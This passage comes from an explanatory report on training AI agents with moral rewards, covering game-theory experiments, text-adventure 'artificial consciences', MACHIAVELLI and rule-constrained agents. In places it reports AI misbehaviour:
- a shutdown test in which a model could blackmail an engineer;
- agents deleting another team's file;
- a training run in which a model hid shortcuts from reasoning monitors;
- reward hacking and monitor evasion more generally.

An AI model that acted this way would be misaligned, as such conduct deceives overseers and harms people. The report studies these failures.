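| Any two of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperated in every run |
| Selfish agent with any of those four | The selfish agent exploited its partner in every run |
| Selfish agent with a selfish or equality agent | Both defected |
| Two equality agents | Both defected in half the runs |
| Equality agent with any of the four cooperators | The equality agent exploited its partner in 15–20 per cent of runs |

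The utilitarian agent predictably learned to cooperate, since its reward made cooperation the better move every time. The results that the rewards did not directly specify are more informative, and they mostly concern exploitation.

The utilitarian agent's generosity did not serve its own goal very well. Suppose a selfish agent faces a partner that plays *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With the 2023 payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 to the selfish agent. Always defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22, so the selfish agent does better by cooperating. A utilitarian agent that answered each defection with one of its own could in principle have raised the joint payoff from 5 a round to 6. Instead it kept cooperating, which gave its selfish partner no reason to stop defecting.

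The exploitation of the deontological agent is odder, because the agent earns 0 for either move after a partner has defected. In the set-up that Tennant and colleagues describe, every table entry starts at zero. Rewards for cooperating never change an entry, and the entries for defecting against a defector also stay at zero. The agent therefore values both moves equally, and it probably always cooperates with defectors because of how the program breaks ties, so it would be a mistake to call the result a weakness of deontology.

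The equality agent lowered its own reward by exploiting cooperators, because it was rewarded only for equal payoffs. Tennant and colleagues traced this to unfinished learning, and with longer training the agent slowly came to cooperate. In the 10,000 rounds they reported, it achieved less equality than the other moral agents.

Tennant and colleagues also tried two games in which selfishness is less of an obstacle to cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and two selfish agents both cooperated in 21 per cent of runs. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation has the highest payoff, and selfish agents reached it with the four cooperative types in over 55 per cent of runs. These agents were still selfish and only their payoffs had changed, so a high rate of cooperation alone is weak evidence about why an agent cooperates.

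### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their partners, so an agent could avoid a bad partner, which it cannot do in a fixed pair. Their populations had 16 deep Q-learning agents of nine types: the selfish agent, four of the moral agents and four agents with reversed rewards, such as an anti-utilitarian that tries to minimise the joint payoff and an aggressive agent that earns 5 for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw everybody's last move, picked a partner and played one round with it.

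In populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, about 70 per cent of agents were cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, the figure was about 60 per cent, even though the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time. The figure was lower because these agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then defected against them.

The reason is the penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move. The agents moved at random 5 per cent of the time, so a deontological agent defected by accident in about 2.5 per cent of its games. Against such a partner, each accident carried a penalty of 5, for an expected loss of 0.125 a game. An agent could avoid this loss by playing only with partners who had just defected, because no move against them brought a penalty.

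These agents earned the least game reward of any type, while the partners that exploited them did especially well. Tennant and colleagues describe the behaviour as self-sabotaging, but it was a success by the standard of the deontological reward. A person could likewise keep every promise by never making any. The designer presumably wanted agents that treat cooperators well, but the reward only penalised treating them badly.

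Equality agents had a better influence on others than utilitarian agents did. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but in a population with an equality majority they cooperated close to 40 per cent of the time. With a utilitarian majority, the rate fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training. A likely explanation is that an equality agent gains by matching its partner, so a selfish agent that defects can expect defection in return, while utilitarian agents gave it no such reason to cooperate.

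### What remains of duty and kindness

The penalty for betraying a cooperator retains two features of deontology, since it concerns what the agent does and is the same size however much the partner loses. But the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whom Tennant and colleagues cite, asked whether everyone could act on the principle behind an act, and thought that an act had moral worth only if done from duty. The agent receives a finished rule, a norm of reciprocity drawn from research on human cooperation, and does not have to consider whether everyone could act on it or why anyone should.

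The 2024 study included a "malicious deontological" agent, which earns a reward of 5 for betraying a player who has just cooperated. Its reward formula differs from the deontological agent's only in sign, so the formula's structure cannot be what makes the deontological rule moral.

Some economists have used a reward closer to Kant's question. *Homo moralis* is a model of a person who gives weight 1 − κ to their own payoff and weight κ to what they would earn if the other player acted in the same way. With the later payoffs, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4(1 − κ) + 1κ, or 4 − 3κ, while cooperating is worth 3. The agent therefore cooperates if κ is above one third, and the same threshold applies against a defector. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used this model to write training examples for the language model GPT-4o. The reward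 does take into account what would happen if both players acted the same way, but it still values that outcome by the agent's own payoff.

Expressing kindness as a reward loses more of the concept than expressing duty as one. The kindness reward depends on neither the partner's payoff nor anything the partner has done, so an agent could earn it without a partner. If the payoffs changed so that "cooperating" hurt the partner, the agent would continue to cooperate, whereas a kind person would stop.

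Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement very simplified forms of the theories. A more serious problem for interpretation is that four of the five moral agents behaved identically in the prisoner's dilemma. An observer could not have told the utilitarian from the deontologist, or either from an agent that simply preferred the action labelled C. Distinguishing them requires situations in which the theories prescribe different actions.

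### A bonus for helping the worst off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) turns another theory into a reward. The philosopher John Rawls argued that unequal arrangements should benefit the people who have least. Woodgate and colleagues express this as *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off individual as well off as possible. Their agents, called RAWL·E, receive a bonus of 0.4 if a move raises the lowest well-being in the group, and lose 0.4 if they could have raised it but chose another move.

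Four deep Q-learning agents gather berries on a grid, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one version, each agent can pick only from its own garden plot, and some plots produce more than others. An agent's well-being depends on its health and the number of berries it carries. The comparison agents have no maximin bonus, but do receive a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

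Suppose an agent can either eat a berry or throw it to the worst-off neighbour. A comparison agent earns 1 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, so eating gives it the higher immediate reward. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating but loses 0.4 for ignoring its neighbour, which leaves 0.4. Throwing earns it 0.5 plus a 0.4 bonus, or 0.9, so the bonus makes throwing the better immediate choice.

The averages over 2,000 test episodes, each lasting up to 50 steps, were as follows:

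| Measure, garden-plot version | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents were rewarded for raising the minimum, so its increase is unsurprising. The rise in total well-being is more interesting, because sharing could have lowered it. The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was less than one step. Woodgate and colleagues also gave RAWL·E agents smaller rewards than the comparison agents for eating and finding berries, so that the maximin bonus would not give them more reward in total. The two groups therefore differed in both the bonus and these rewards. A third group with the smaller rewards and no bonus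 would have shown how much each change contributed.

The bonus is a loose version of Rawls's theory. He proposed his principles for a society's basic institutions, and supported them by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The bonus includes his conclusion but not this argument. The agents also do not give strict priority to the worst off, because an agent in the example would do better to eat the berry and accept the penalty if eating earned more than 1.3. A tiny improvement for the worst-off agent earns the same bonus as a large one.

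Woodgate and colleagues call a behaviour a norm once 90 per cent of the agents have adopted it. One example is an agent throwing berries when it is healthy, has some berries and has a neighbour in a bad state. They compare the penalty an agent gives itself to guilt. But no agent responds to another's failure to share, so in this report's terms the experiment produced a regularity rather than a norm.

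### Would the habit last?

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to most ways of making reinforcement learning ethical. An agent can obey hand-written rules without acquiring any lasting habit, and a single combined reward hides the trade-offs between moral considerations and can be gamed by the agent. They prefer to treat virtues such as honesty as *dispositions*, meaning tendencies in an agent's policy that persist when circumstances change.

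They propose to test for dispositions by intervention. A *partner swap* replaces the other agents, and an *incentive flip* changes which behaviour is rewarded. An honest agent should stay honest with new partners and when lying earns more reward. They have not run these tests, and the 2023 prisoner's dilemma experiments did not include a partner swap, since each agent learned and played with a single partner.

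The proposal improves on counting good acts in one fixed game, but the experimenter still has to decide whether the agent keeps learning after the incentives change. If learning stops and the agent cannot observe the new incentives, its behaviour will persist automatically. If learning continues, the kindness agent will pass the test however the incentives change, even if cooperation has become harmful, because its reward ignores the payoffs. Virtue requires an agent both to resist temptation and to respond when the moral facts change, and a test of persistence covers only the first requirement.

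One method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend is *affinity-based reinforcement learning*. The designer specifies how a virtuous agent would tend to act, in the form of a policy π₀, and penalises the learning agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where R is the ordinary reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those in π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier researchers tested this in a role-playing game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which a player works as a border inspector. The higher they set λ, the closer the agent came to the virtuous pattern.

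In the prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate how such a disposition responds to temptation. If π₀ cooperates with probability 0.9 and defecting earns the agent g more than cooperating, the best probability of cooperating is 0.9 − g / 2λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 5, the agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time when g is 1 and 40 per cent when g is 5. When g is 9, it never cooperates, so a large enough gain overrides the disposition, as it did in the flower bed example.

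Ghasemi and Crowley also recommend keeping moral objectives separate instead of adding them up, learning from imperfect role models, and using a controller that applies fixed safety rules before choosing between a virtue-based and a utilitarian policy. But they suggest that it may be impossible for a standard reinforcement-learning agent to use any of this guidance without eventually turning it back into a single reward. The affinity method already does this, since it subtracts the penalty for unvirtuous behaviour from the same total as everything else.

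### A language model plays the same game

A language model might apply what it learns in the prisoner's dilemma to other situations, which an agent with a four-row table cannot do. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt showed the payoff table, the previous moves and the points they had earned. It did not mention cooperation, defection or prisoners. It called the two moves "action1" and "action2", and the model had to answer with one of them.

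The researchers trained the model with PPO for 1,000 episodes, using five random seeds for each reward. The opponent was either a tit-for-tat player or another copy of the model that was also learning. The four rewards were the game payoff, the utilitarian sum, the deontological penalty, and the payoff and penalty together. The penalty was now 3, and the model lost 6 points for an answer that named neither action.

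Against tit for tat, the model trained on game payoffs learned to defect. The utilitarian version learned to cooperate, and the deontological version learned almost never to defect against a cooperator. Even a selfish player does better over many moves by cooperating with tit for tat, since always cooperating earns 3 points a move, while always defecting soon earns only 1. The model trained on game payoffs probably learned to defect because training credited each answer only with the points from that move.

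The combined reward shows duty competing with self-interest. With these payoffs, defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating, so a penalty of 3 is enough to prevent it from betraying cooperators. The trained model avoided such betrayals, while cooperating and defecting about equally often overall. If the payoffs were more than three times as large and the penalty stayed the same, the agent would gain more from betrayal than it lost to the penalty.

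Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to be selfish for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy during training. In later tests, it played much like the models that had received only moral rewards.

They tested whether the training transferred to four other two-player games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, though it mostly defected against one that had just defected. This is good evidence that it had learned a conditional rule and could apply it to unfamiliar payoffs.

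The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever its opponent had done, even in a game where the players had to defect to get the highest total. Tennant and colleagues suggest either that it learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in training, or that it could not take the opponent's last move into account. On the first explanation, "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so nothing favoured the more general principle and the model learned the simpler one.

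In another test, the researchers kept the training names, "action1" and "action2", but swapped their meanings. The model's behaviour changed, which showed that it depended partly on the names themselves. In the new pair of names, "action3" and "action4", the lower number again stood for cooperation, so a model that simply preferred the lower number would make the same choices as the utilitarian model.

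The prisoner's dilemma may also be a poor game for training moral behaviour. *Pedagogical Games* trained language models on numerical games with moral rewards and no moral language, then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Training reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent, but only with repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Games of reciprocity between two players did not have this effect. The public goods games also had to be neither too simple nor too complex for the model.

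The choice of game also affects cooperation without any moral training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in games where the profitable move was also unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. This may be because players can contribute part of their money in a public goods game but have only two choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

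### Dilemmas in words

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model on written moral dilemmas instead of games. They began with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger language model, reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an action for each. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas for which it did not choose the same action under all three theories. They used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

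They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. It received a reward of 3 for choosing the action that matched the target theory, −1 for the other action, and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also received 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a limit of 2. A wrong choice with the full keyword bonus therefore earned 1, still less than the 3 for a right choice with no keywords. But keywords could raise the reward for a right choice from 3 to 5 even if the reasoning had nothing to do with the decision, which rewards the facsimile that Haas and colleagues warn about.

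In the test, the prompt did not mention any moral theory. The models scored as follows:

| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores are shares that add up to 1, not percentages of dilemmas. An and Du calculate how often the model's choices match each theory, then convert the three match rates into scores with a formula that exaggerates differences. With one typical setting, match rates of 80, 30 and 30 per cent would become scores of 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07. The published scores are also the best that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance. The deontological model, for example, peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

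Still, the utilitarian model clearly learned something it could apply to dilemmas it had not seen, though it is less clear that this was utilitarianism. In one dilemma, a soldier can kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude's utilitarian kills him, while its deontologist and virtue ethicist refuse. Many utilitarians would refuse too, because armies that kill the wounded make wars worse for everyone. The model learned to agree with Claude's version of a utilitarian, perhaps partly by learning to prefer the more drastic option.

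Training for virtue ethics only lowered the score. An and Du suggest that training did not help because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. But a starting score of 0.586 left a lot of room for improvement. Alternatively, questions about what kind of person to be may not reliably favour one of two actions, in which case the labels gave the model little to learn from.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested transfer in much larger systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour, so a designer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

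Other training carried over better. Examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 per cent, and examples that also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour reduced it to 3 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. The model was advising somebody else and had no opportunity to blackmail an engineer, so it could not have improved just by memorising the right response to the test. This is better evidence of general learning than a high score after training on similar cases, although it does not show that the model acts for the reasons it gives.

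Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could adopt different values depending on the documents. The examples alone did not determine which principle a model learned, just as the prisoner's dilemma had not determined whether Gemma should maximise the total or always cooperate.

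## Text adventures with an artificial conscience: how moral penalties go wrong

The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so a designer can write down the moral value of each. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and can respond with an enormous number of typed commands, such as "take lamp". In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a language model to recognise immoral commands.

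### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues worked with 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every place where the player could do something morally significant. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. A "bad" label means that the act is bad *pro tanto*, so something counts against it but other considerations might outweigh this. Stealing a murderer's weapon would therefore still count as theft.

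The labels show that the games' points have little to do with morality. One game gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another punishes torture and ruffling leaves equally. In expert walkthroughs written to reach the maximum score, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent chooses a command in several steps. A small language model, GPT-2, suggests commands that fit the scene. A deep Q-learning network then estimates Q(c,a), the points that command a is likely to lead to in context c. A second language model, the "artificial conscience", turns the command into a sentence such as "I take lamp." and gives it a score f(a) for how immoral it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained this model on short everyday scenarios with moral judgements attached. Finally, the program adjusts the estimate:

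Q′(c,a) = Q(c,a) − P × 1[f(a) > τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the immorality score is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The penalty P was 10, large enough to rule out almost any command that the conscience flagged. This technique is called *policy shaping*, because it changes the agent's choices without changing its reward. The agent never saw the students' labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues reserved for scoring its behaviour.

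Each agent started from five different points in every game and could enter up to 100 commands per episode. The immorality score adds up the seriousness of harmful acts towards others in an episode.

| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing at random | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
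| Agent with a conscience that reads the labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The artificial conscience reduced immorality by 39 per cent and hardly affected progress. About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three others.

None of the agents got far enough in the games to properly test Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that a conscience can steer agents towards moral behaviour without sacrificing performance. For each per cent of the game completed, the agent without a conscience scored 0.85 for immorality, while the expert walkthroughs scored 0.14. Most of the agent's harm was therefore pointless, and avoiding it would not have hurt performance. The experts took few unnecessary immoral actions and still scored 14 for immorality over a whole game, which suggests that the games cannot be finished without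 doing some wrong. An agent that played well enough to reach the scenes where wrongdoing is necessary would have to choose between acting morally and making progress.

For a bachelor's thesis that borrows the title *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Timmerman (2023) worked with four fellow students to relabel one game, a murder mystery called *Suspect*, according to five moral values, including care and loyalty. An agent that weighed all five and always took the command with the highest adjusted value made no progress. Timmerman ran each setting only once, so this is weak evidence about other games.

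Hendrycks and colleagues also tried putting the penalty in the reward, by subtracting 0.5 for every act that the conscience flagged. This reduced immorality only to 2.15. Even with the students' labels in place of the conscience, immorality fell only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for policy shaping with the same labels. This is probably because an agent can earn back 0.5, whereas the penalty of 10 in policy shaping worked as a ban. However, a penalty in the reward has the advantage that it can depend on what actually happened. Timmerman mentions the command "light candles with match", which sounds harmless but makes the room explode.

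### MACHIAVELLI and the price of good behaviour

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games in which the player picks each action from a list. Its labels cover more than half a million scenes and measure harm in three ways. *Violations* are acts such as deception, theft and killing. *Disutility* counts the acts that leave other characters worse off. *Power* adds up the agent's money, physical power, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being. The power measure can detect an agent that gains control over everyone else without breaking any rule, which a list of forbidden acts would miss.

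*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of the games. On the harm measures, an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
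| Trained on points, steered afterwards | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |

Compared with random play, training on points alone more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62 per cent. The artificial conscience, which worked much as it did in Jiminy Cricket, removed about nine tenths of the extra violations, but the agent lost about a ninth of the extra points. These agents played much better than the ones in Jiminy Cricket, so this is stronger evidence that a conscience can prevent a lot of harm with little loss of score. But matching the violations of random play is a low standard, because choosing at random in a story full of murders is not good behaviour.

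The last row of the table shows Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which leaves the trained agent alone and adjusts its choices during play. They trained classifiers on other games to recognise each kind of harm, then mixed the classifiers' preferences with the agent's:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent would steal with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives stealing a probability of 0.2. With α at 0.5, the agent steals with probability 0.55. The row averages results at this setting over agents that were each steered away from one kind of harm. These agents lost most of their advantage in points because the classifier, which was not based on points, had half the weight in every choice. But a designer can change α, or the kind of harm to avoid, without training the agent again. The same control can also make an agent behave worse, and Mujtaba and colleagues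 showed that it could reverse the effect of training with a conscience.

The AI Safety Newsletter describes a public dashboard that tests leading language models on both MACHIAVELLI and the Infocom games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had such models play the 25 Infocom games for up to 500 commands, with no training on the games and no separate conscience. GPT-5 completed 37.8 per cent of the average game, and 70.0 per cent when it could read the official hint booklets. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3.68 per cent of 2021, because Phan and colleagues measured progress by story milestones instead of points and allowed longer episodes. Later models are more capable than GPT-5.

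Phan and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that agents must do more harm to make more progress. Without hints, GPT-5 made more progress than Grok 4 and had a lower harm score, 17.2 against 30.4. With hints, GPT-5's progress nearly doubled, while its harm score rose by about a quarter.

### Thirty points for a theft

Suppose a theft is worth 30 points and the penalty for it is 20. Stealing leaves the agent 10 points better off, so it steals. As with the flower bed, the weighted sum lets the agent break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Under certain conditions, a large enough weight provably secures compliance, but choosing the weight requires some idea of how much the agent could gain by doing wrong.

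The conscience must also detect a wrong for the penalty to apply. If the penalty is 40 but the conscience detects only 60 per cent of thefts, the expected penalty is 24 and the agent still gains by stealing. The conscience would have to detect more than 75 per cent of thefts to make stealing a net loss. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can make this worse, because an agent may get better at evading the monitor. The designer could raise the penalty, but then every false alarm would matter more. A conscience that mistook "kill the lights" for violence could stop the agent from switching off lights. The model in Jiminy Cricket answered only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of moral questions correctly, so missed wrongs and false alarms were probably both common.

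Rewarding good acts as well as penalising bad ones creates another problem. If an agent gains 1 point for each kind act and loses 20 for a theft, an agent that steals once and does twenty kind acts has a moral score of zero, the same as one that does neither, even though its kindness to others did not help the person it robbed.

Multiplying an agent's reward by a score for how acceptable each act is, instead of adding the two, has its own faults. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated post office where agents earned points for stamping forms but lost the points for one form when they stopped to help customers. Two agents trained with multiplied rewards learned to help almost nobody. This would be expected if helping earned no points, since zero multiplied by any score is still zero. A third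 agent, which used policy shaping instead, helped far more often and earned about 40 per cent of the highest score.

One of the rewards that multiplied game points by a moral score could favour wrongdoing in a game that takes points away, because the moral score was negative for acts that the classifier judged unacceptable. If such an act lost the agent 5 points and had a moral score of −2, the agent would receive a reward of 10.

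In all these examples, the agent does what its reward function favours. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the term *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, for scoring well in ways the designer never wanted. It also happens outside games. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Across Gray Swan's scenarios, the rate of such behaviour ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

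### One harm in ten episodes, or ten harms in one

Suppose one agent causes one harm in each of ten episodes, while another causes ten harms in a single episode and none in the other nine. Both average one harm per episode, and with a penalty of 20 per harm both lose 200 in total. Any linear penalty gives the two agents the same total, and they look the same in a table that reports only averages.

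A limit of one harm per episode does distinguish the two agents, as long as it applies to each episode separately. Both meet the limit on average, but the second far exceeds it in its one bad episode. Let G be the outcome of an episode and u the designer's way of judging it. The designer can judge the average outcome, u(E[G]), or average the judgements of each episode, E[u(G)]. These are always equal for a linear penalty but can differ for a limit.

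Singh and colleagues trained agents on both kinds of objective in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and fights monsters. Their main test, No Killing, forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows and snails. These creatures are easy food, though an agent can also grow plants. An agent trained only on the game reward killed at least one of them in 95 per cent of its episodes.

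With a budget of one kill, the per-episode objective is

U = σ(12(1.5 − v)) × R − v

where R is the game reward for the whole episode, v is the number of kills, and σ is a function that moves smoothly from 0 to 1. The σ term works like a gate. With no kills or one, it is very close to 1 and the agent keeps its game reward. With two kills it falls to about 0.002, and nearly all of the reward disappears.

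Suppose an agent would earn 34 without killing, and each kill adds 2.5 to its game reward, which is roughly what Singh and colleagues estimated. U is then 34 with no kills, about 35.4 with one and about −1.9 with two, so the agent gains by using its budget. Under a linear penalty of 1 per kill, the scores would be 34, 35.5 and 37, and the agent would gain from every further kill.

The agent's observations have to include how much of its budget it has used, so Singh and colleagues added the running totals to them. The delivery robot's state would likewise have to include its promise to the gardener. Giving the running totals to an agent with a linear penalty hardly changed its worst episodes, so the added information alone does not explain the results.

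Singh and colleagues compared the budget agent with one that had a fixed penalty of 1 per kill and one trained by the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty during training when the average number of kills is above a limit, here 0.5 per episode, and lowers it when the average is below. They chose agents with similar game rewards and tested each kind over about 2,400 episodes, using three training runs.

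| Agent | Average game reward | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The budget agent kept to its limit in 99.6 per cent of episodes and earned about as much as the Lagrangian agent. The linear agent killed nearly twice as often overall, so the budget agent's apparently large advantage over it partly reflects less killing, not only a better distribution of kills across episodes. A linear agent with a heavier penalty averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes but earned only 32.9. The comparison between the budget and Lagrangian agents is fairer, and the difference between them is small.

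The difference was larger in a second test, which allowed agents to cut eight units of wood per episode and counted every further unit as a violation. The budget agent went more than one unit over in 10 per cent of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent did so in 55 per cent. In their worst tenth of episodes, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent 3.73. This evidence is less reliable, because one training run collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use the budget. A third test, on attacking distant monsters, was uninformative because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked them.

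Singh and colleagues defend the budget by arguing that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. This is true, but it also holds within an episode, where sparing a second cow does not undo the killing of the first. The argument therefore supports counting every kill, and by that count the budget agent did slightly worse than the Lagrangian agent, with 1.7 kills per 1,000 steps against 1.6. A budget of one also lets an agent kill a cow in every episode without exceeding it.

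A limit per episode makes more sense when harms get worse as they accumulate. A forest, for example, can survive the loss of a few trees but not of fifty. A limit per episode also makes sense if each episode involves different people, each of whom is owed some protection. If the act should never happen, the limit should be zero. Singh and colleagues trained an agent with a limit of zero, and it killed almost nothing and earned 30.9, compared with 37.1 for the unconstrained agent.

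### Penalising the sign of a wrong

All of these limits depend on counting the right thing. Singh and colleagues could count dead cows directly in the game's data. The artificial conscience in Jiminy Cricket had access only to the words of a command, and the same act can be described in many ways. Timmerman found that a classifier scoring individual words missed thefts because the games' command for stealing is often just "take".

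Al Nahian and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. Their classifier had learned from *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other well. It gave average acceptability scores of 0.363 to "help teammates" and 0.345 to "annoy teammates". In another of their worlds, a superhero could stop a bank robbery peacefully or violently. Paid online workers had written three sets of descriptions for the same actions. With two of these sets, the agent learned to prefer the peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier misjudged some of the descriptions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions.

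Similarly, a reward can reinforce the outward sign of a good act. One of Timmerman's agents received credit for acts labelled as caring, which included dancing with another guest, and the agent danced repeatedly. Its immorality score stopped rising because dancing harms nobody, but this is little evidence of whether it would have cared for anyone who needed help.

The same mistake can affect much larger models. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run in which the model's score depended on its written reasoning as well as its answers. A model scored this way can avoid losing marks for shortcuts either by taking fewer or by writing about them less.

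During training in this run, the model used wording related to shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the wording would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot.

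This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run that left the written reasoning out of the scoring, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, since ordinary training for a high score could have produced those too.

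## Pac-Man under a rulebook: constraints, guarantees and duties that arise after a breach

In the text adventures, designers had to guess how large a moral penalty should be, and an agent broke the rule whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) showed how to calculate a weight for the moral penalty large enough that an agent never gains overall by doing wrong. Designers must still decide which acts are wrong when the rules have exceptions, conflict, or impose duties on an agent that has already broken one. Emery Neufeld and others at TU Wien in Vienna have worked on this problem with a rulebook for Pac-Man.

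### The price of a trip to the bin

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test their method in the Public Civility Game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path, with another agent nearby. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts the other agent if that agent is standing there, or take the rubbish to a bin, which is slower. The first agent earns a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every move before that.

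A second reward represents the value of civility. The agent loses 1 for hitting the other agent, which breaks a norm, and gains 1 for using the bin, which is praiseworthy. Throwing the rubbish aside harmlessly earns 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate norms from praise because some acts are *supererogatory*, or good but beyond what duty requires. They call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible.

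The agent trains on a single combined reward:

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

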